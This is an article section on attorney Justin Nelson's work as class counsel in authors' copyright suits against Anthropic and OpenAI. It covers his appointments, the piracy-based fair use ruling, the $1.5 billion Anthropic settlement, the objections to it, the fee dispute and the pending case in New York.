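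In the article, the three lawyers imagine a 16-year-old in 2000 who downloads an 'N Sync album from the file-sharing service Napster, partly as inspiration for a garage boy band. They argue that this was copyright infringement. By the same argument, an AI company breaks the law as soon as it copies a pirated book, even if training a model on that book would be fair use.

The article probably came out after the firms had sued Anthropic, since Susman Godfrey's *Justin Nelson, Rohit Nath, and Craig Smyser Write Article on Copyright Infringement* describes the three as lead counsel in that case. Parts of the idea were older. Nelson had argued in his complaint for Sancton that people who learn from books at least buy them or borrow them from libraries that bought them. Albergotti, a journalist who thought his own book was probably in the training data and did not much mind, wrote on the day of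 the Sancton suit that AI companies should have to buy a copy. The lawyers added the argument that the download was a separate violation, which a court could judge apart from the training. Nath, who led the authors' side on summary judgment, told Todd that this "ended up being the difference" when Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025.

At a scheduling conference on October 10, 2024, Alsup asked each side, without warning, to summarize its arguments in two minutes. The authors' lawyer included the piracy argument, and Alsup replied, "A very good, short summary. You get an A plus." The grade was for following his instructions, and he added that he didn't have to agree with all of the summary. Geman and Nelson quoted the grade when they asked him to approve the settlement, but they did not say which lawyer had spoken.

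### The OpenAI appointment

By early 2025, twelve copyright suits against OpenAI were pending in California and New York. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, to combine them into a multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles similar cases from different courts before trial. OpenAI wanted the cases in Northern California, according to the panel's *Transfer Order*, but the panel sent them to Judge Stein in New York.

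This put the Saveri firm and Boies Schiller Flexner, which had been running the authors' cases in California, in the same court as Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. In the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025), the lawyers asked Stein to appoint all four firms to lead, with a steering committee of two more firms and Butterick to advise them.

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted one lawyer with authority to speak for all the authors. They complained that the authors "have not identified any leader at all," as quoted in *MDL case OpenAI wants plaintiffs to pick a lead attorney* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The authors' lawyers replied that the existing arrangement worked and that the companies had the most to gain from disrupting it.

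On May 22, Stein told the authors to choose one interim class counsel, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues case management order for MDL suits v. OpenAI* (2025). But he appointed six lawyers from four firms to lead the news organizations' cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) lists Crosby and Brook among them.

Nelson and Geman still did not agree on a single lead and instead proposed splitting the authors' suits, with a lead for each part. Stein rejected this and appointed Nelson alone on May 30, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein appoints Justin A. Nelson of Susman Godfey as Interim Lead* (2025). Stein clearly wanted one person to make decisions for the authors, but why he preferred Nelson to Geman is less clear. The appointment meant that partners at Nelson's firm now led both the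 authors' cases and the news cases.

### The Anthropic appointment

On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class of people and companies with rights in books that Anthropic had downloaded from Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror. He appointed two firms, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, as class counsel rather than individual lawyers, so Nelson is co-lead class counsel as the head of Susman Godfrey's team, alongside Geman for Lieff Cabraser.

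Alsup explained his choice in one paragraph. He found that the firms had experience with class actions, including copyright cases, were already representing related plaintiffs against other AI companies, and did "not hesitate to go to trial." He cited a declaration by Geman and Nelson themselves for all of these findings.

The two firms had also listed Cowan DeBaets as additional counsel for the class, but Alsup left it out. That December, he wrote about other firms that had joined the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025): "A law firm cannot appoint itself class counsel by showing up." After Alsup had stopped hearing cases, the court's *Order on Final Approval* (2026) confirmed the appointment of the two firms.

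### The firm's record and Nelson's own

Susman Godfrey's work investigating the claims gave it a better case for leading the Anthropic suit than the OpenAI one. It had helped bring the Anthropic suit and uncover the larger downloads. Saveri's firm, however, had sued OpenAI almost five months before Nelson did. When Susman Godfrey's lawyers for The New York Times sought to lead the news cases, they told Stein that courts "routinely select firms that initiated the operative claims." By that reasoning, Saveri had the stronger claim to lead the authors against OpenAI. But Susman Godfrey had done a good deal of work by then, including sending technical experts to inspect OpenAI's training data.

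The firm's experience is easier to establish. Its most relevant class actions concerned music royalties:

- **Spotify:** Susman Godfrey was co-lead counsel for songwriters and other owners of compositions who said the streaming service had not paid them. The firm reports a settlement "valued at $112 million," wording that suggests not all of it was cash.
- **Sirius XM:** As co-lead counsel in a suit against the satellite radio company, the firm reports winning $25.5 million and additional royalties.

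In the Spotify case, as in the authors' suits, one company had used the work of many copyright owners, most of whom could not have afforded to sue alone. The firm had also shown that it would take a class action to trial when it won a $4.7 billion jury verdict against the National Football League over the league's "Sunday Ticket" television package. The trial judge threw out the award, and the case was on appeal in September 2025.

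In the declaration, Nelson named no class action that he himself had led before the AI suits. He listed the music cases and the football verdict as the firm's work. He listed Dominion, the rental car settlement, his appointment in the OpenAI cases and various honors under his own name. Dominion was a single company, and he described the rental car matter as a set of cases for a group of people, not a class action.

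Nelson's colleagues had more class action experience. Nath was co-lead counsel in a class action for life insurance policyholders that settled for $307.5 million, and he had helped win $21 million for textbook authors from the publisher Cengage. Another partner on the Anthropic team, Jordan Connors, represented residents of Flint, Michigan, in a $641 million settlement over the city's contaminated water. The authors' lawyers told Stein that Nelson and Nath had "decades of combined experience in class actions and intellectual property cases." Nelson contributed patent trials and large, fast-moving cases to that total, and Nath contributed more of the class actions.

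The article on pirated data is good evidence that the team knew the law, especially since Alsup later treated pirated copies separately. Nelson was also advising on a project about civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential statements of the law. Cowan DeBaets brought a specialist copyright practice to the OpenAI case.

Class counsel were unlikely to run short of lawyers or money. Susman Godfrey had more than 160 lawyers in 2025 and Lieff Cabraser more than 125, and each put seven on the Anthropic case. Class counsel usually pay a suit's expenses until it succeeds, and Susman Godfrey had advanced more than $4 million in the life insurance case. When Alsup widened the proposed class to include publishers, he saw "no inkling class counsel was unwilling or unable to take on the work." Within a month of their appointment, the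 two firms brought in two other firms to deal with publishers. Alsup later wrote that class counsel could and should have done most of that work themselves.

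## Nelson's work as class counsel against Anthropic and OpenAI

At the October 2024 conference, Alsup set the Anthropic trial for December 1, 2025, which gave Nelson and Geman about a year to prepare. Nelson told Law Disrupted, a legal podcast, that he had presented two theories at the conference. The first was that the downloads were illegal, as on Napster, and the second was that training on the books was not fair use. He was therefore probably the lawyer who earned Alsup's "A plus."

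### Gathering the evidence

Nelson told Todd that the two firms worked as a single team and divided the briefs, depositions and other work between them. Most steps are therefore hard to credit to one person. By December 2025, Lieff Cabraser had recorded about 13,100 hours on the case and Susman Godfrey about 9,300.

Much of that time went into finding out what Anthropic had copied, which turned out to be far more than Books3. Anthropic let the authors' lawyers read its source code only on its own premises, with advance notice and no internet connection. The two sides fought over 17 discovery motions. The authors' lawyers also subpoenaed outsiders, including Amazon, Google, two large publishers and the group behind Pirate Library Mirror.

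According to Geman and Nelson, Anthropic handed over more than 80,000 documents, totaling over 2 million pages, with about 1.6 million of those pages arriving in the 39 days between class certification and the settlement. The two sides conducted 20 depositions, nine of them in August 2025. The authors' lawyers questioned several of Anthropic's founders and the people who had downloaded the pirate libraries. Geman and Nelson gave these figures while asking Alsup to approve the settlement, but he agreed that both sides knew the facts reasonably well by then.

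### The fair use ruling

Anthropic asked for summary judgment in March 2025, before the lawyers had finished gathering evidence. It argued that acquiring books to train language models was always fair use. Nath led the authors' response.

In June, Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, mainly because he considered it "transformative," meaning that it used the books for a new and different purpose. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books and scanning them for training. But he refused to dismiss the claims over books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had saved more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" and would not necessarily use them all for training, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

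The authors had therefore lost on training, which Nelson said was the main focus of their original complaint, and the case continued on the piracy argument. They had not won on piracy either, because Alsup had only denied Anthropic's motion. He later wrote that their case on the downloads was strong but that "success is not assured." Reuters nonetheless described the December trial as one that would decide how much Anthropic owed.

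### From mediation to settlement

Alsup certified the class in July, which greatly increased what Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to review that decision, calling it a "death knell" that could force the company to settle whatever the merits. It also asked Alsup to pause the case, but he refused on August 11.

An earlier attempt at mediation had failed. On August 19, the two sides met for a full day at Susman Godfrey's New York office with Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge, as mediator. They made progress but did not settle, and kept negotiating. Late on August 25, they signed a binding term sheet, a short document with the main terms of the deal. Fact discovery was four days from ending, and the authors' lawyers were preparing to question Anthropic's chief executive.

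In the full agreement, signed on September 5, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, plus $3,000 for every eligible work beyond 500,000. It could not get any money back, even if few people filed claims. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and stated that it had not used the two libraries to train any commercially released model. In return, the copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept the right to sue over text its models produce and over anything the company does in the future.

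### How much each book was worth

To find out which books qualified, the authors' lawyers and their experts matched about seven million files against publishing data and copyright registrations. Many of the matching records were duplicates, and many files did not meet the class requirements. The final list had 482,460 works, which makes the settlement worth about $3,109 per work before fees and costs.

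Had the authors won at trial, they could have claimed statutory damages, sums set by the Copyright Act for each infringed work and available without proof of actual loss. The jury would have had a very wide range to choose from:

| Outcome | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
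| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Reuters reported that damages could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the maximum award for every work on the final list would have totaled about $72 billion. The settlement was roughly four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

Nelson told Todd that the authors could have received anything from nothing to $150,000 per work, and that they would have received the higher sums only if Anthropic could pay them. He cited a 2023 study that found $750 was the most common award. He also told Law Disrupted that Alsup had raised the possibility of basing damages on the price of a used book, which would have favored the minimum award. Nath pointed out that another federal judge had recently ruled against authors suing Meta, which had also used Library Genesis. If the Ninth Circuit had reversed the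 class certification, most of the authors would have had to sue on their own or drop their claims.

These are good reasons to settle, although the study may not reliably predict what a jury would have done to a company that downloaded seven million pirated books. The lawyers also had a financial interest in settling, since it secured their fee. This is partly why a judge has to approve a class settlement.

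### Alsup's questions

Alsup was skeptical when Nelson presented the settlement on September 8, 2025. The lawyers had set up a working group, led by the heads of the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers, to advise on how authors and publishers should share the money. Alsup worried that these organizations were making a deal behind the scenes to force on authors. Nelson said the group was meant to make claims easier to file. Alsup replied that class counsel, who represented both authors and publishers, would normally do that work.

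The judge put off his decision and sent the lawyers 34 questions, including what each of the other firms and organizations was doing in the case. Class counsel themselves then wrote a plan for dividing the money. For most books, the author and publisher would each receive half unless they chose another split. Contracts for educational books vary too much for a standard split, so those claimants had to specify their own. A special master, a neutral lawyer appointed by the court, would settle disputes.

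Alsup gave preliminary approval on September 25. "I don't see how you can get a better deal," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*.

### Objections to the settlement

Alsup stopped hearing cases at the end of 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works, and 350 had opted out, keeping their right to sue separately. The court received 54 objections or comments.

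Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little and pointed to the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 per work. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Martínez-Olguín wrote that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. She reasoned that even if the class won, statutory damages across so many works might have been large enough to raise constitutional problems, and appeals would have delayed payment for years.

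Others objected because the settlement left their books out. A book qualified only if its U.S. copyright was registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. This rule excluded many self-published and foreign authors, and several Italian publishers complained. Martínez-Olguín replied that the registration rule had allowed the whole class to seek statutory damages, and that owners of excluded books could still sue Anthropic.

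Her answer is correct, but it may not help an author much if their book was never registered. Nelson told Law Disrupted that statutory damages gave the authors a "strong hook" and that they were available to people who had registered before the piracy. Without them, an author would have to prove an actual loss, which for one book might be less than the cost of a lawyer.

One novelist told the judge at the May 14 hearing that she had registered 40 separately published novels under a single number, so the settlement counted them as one work. Martínez-Olguín overruled this objection too, reasoning that the settlement did not affect claims over works not on the list.

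### The fee dispute

Class counsel first asked for a fee of $300 million, or 20 percent of the settlement, which would come out of the class's money. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser would receive $225 million, and the other $75 million would go to three firms that Alsup had never appointed: Cowan DeBaets, Edelson, and Oppenheim & Zebrak. Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak had worked with publishers.

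Alsup opened the September 8 hearing by warning that he would not pay any lawyers except class counsel. Nelson replied that the extra firms had helped the whole class and that he would like to revisit their pay later. Alsup answered that those firms would "probably never" receive money from the settlement.

On December 23, days before he stepped down, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote an 11-page memorandum opposing the fee request. He complained that class counsel had described the whole $300 million as a fee "to Class Counsel," so readers had to search the attached declarations to learn how much would go to firms not appointed as class counsel. For one of those firms, the proposed payment was about 96 times the value of its hours.

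Alsup also saw a "genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms large fees in return for persuading authors and publishers not to opt out. Anthropic could have canceled the settlement if too many people had opted out. Alsup had not established that anyone had made such a promise, but he ordered all the firms to disclose any fee-sharing agreements and suggested that his successor appoint someone to investigate. Martínez-Olguín later found no sign of fraud or collusion in the settlement.

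Anthropic also objected to the fee request. In March 2026, class counsel reduced it to 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million, and said this covered only their own work, according to Legal Era's *Lawyers behind $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement cut fee bid*.

Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, and awarded class counsel $101,561,111, about 6.8 percent of the settlement. She started with the value of the lawyers' time at their hourly rates, which ranged from $550 to $2,250. This came to about $27.1 million for 34,382 hours, including work they still expected to do. Class counsel's reduced request was almost seven times that amount, which she considered a windfall. She instead multiplied the $27.1 million by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of not being paid. The lawyers will earn an average of about $2,950 an hour.

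She awarded nothing to the three other firms. She is holding back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed, and may reduce it if they work fewer hours than they predicted. The three authors who brought the suit, or their companies, received $15,000 each for their work on it, not the $50,000 class counsel had requested.

### Appeals and payments

Two of the firms left out of the fee award appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) also noted several appeals over the settlement itself. Some authors and publishers who opted out have sued Anthropic separately.

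The first payments to copyright owners went out in the week of November 23, 2026, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). They were $2,203.56 per work, about 70 percent of the total, which suggests a final figure of around $3,150. That is slightly more than $3,109 even after lawyers' fees, probably because only claimed works share the money and Anthropic pays interest. An author with a traditional publisher would usually receive half.

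Anthropic was not due to pay the last $450 million until September 2027. Its stock market listing in November 2026 made the money due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

In October, the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge that the settlement's process for disputing claims was confusing and favored publishers (PayAuthors, *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute*, 2026). Class counsel had consulted the association when planning the claims process.

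### The OpenAI and Microsoft case

Nelson still leads the authors' side against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York as interim class counsel. Judge Stein had not certified a class as of November 20, 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Nelson therefore has less leverage than he had against Anthropic, which faced a certified class and a trial date when it settled.

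The authors asked for summary judgment on part of the case on September 4, 2026 (Authors Guild, 2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI had downloaded books from Library Genesis and Books3. Microsoft replied in October that OpenAI had downloaded them for transformative training, and that Microsoft had downloaded nothing itself, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026).

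Microsoft treats the downloads as part of the training, whereas Nelson's team persuaded Alsup to consider them separately. Stein does not have to follow Alsup. He could reject the piracy argument that led to the Anthropic settlement, or rule for the authors on training, where Alsup ruled against them.

The two sides also disagree about whether the models harm book sales, because judges deciding fair use consider the effect on the market for the original work. The authors' expert got the models to produce 437 word-for-word passages from 43 of the 212 books tested. Microsoft said that records from Copilot, its chatbot, showed no such copying for 202 titles. It also said that print sales of 125 older books had fallen more slowly since ChatGPT and Copilot appeared, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026).

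The evidence about copying is not necessarily contradictory, because an expert may be able to extract passages that ordinary users never try to extract. The sales figures help Microsoft less than they seem to, because they do not show how the books would have sold without chatbots.

A broader argument, known as market dilution, is that AI-generated books will crowd out human authors' work even if they copy none of its wording. At least 44 of the 56 outside briefs that Stein accepted on November 6 discussed it. Twenty-nine of the 56 supported the authors and news organizations, 19 supported the companies, and eight supported neither side. OpenAI cited the U.S. government's brief, among others, in its favor, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

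The parties were finishing their fair use briefs in late November 2026, and Stein had not yet ruled.
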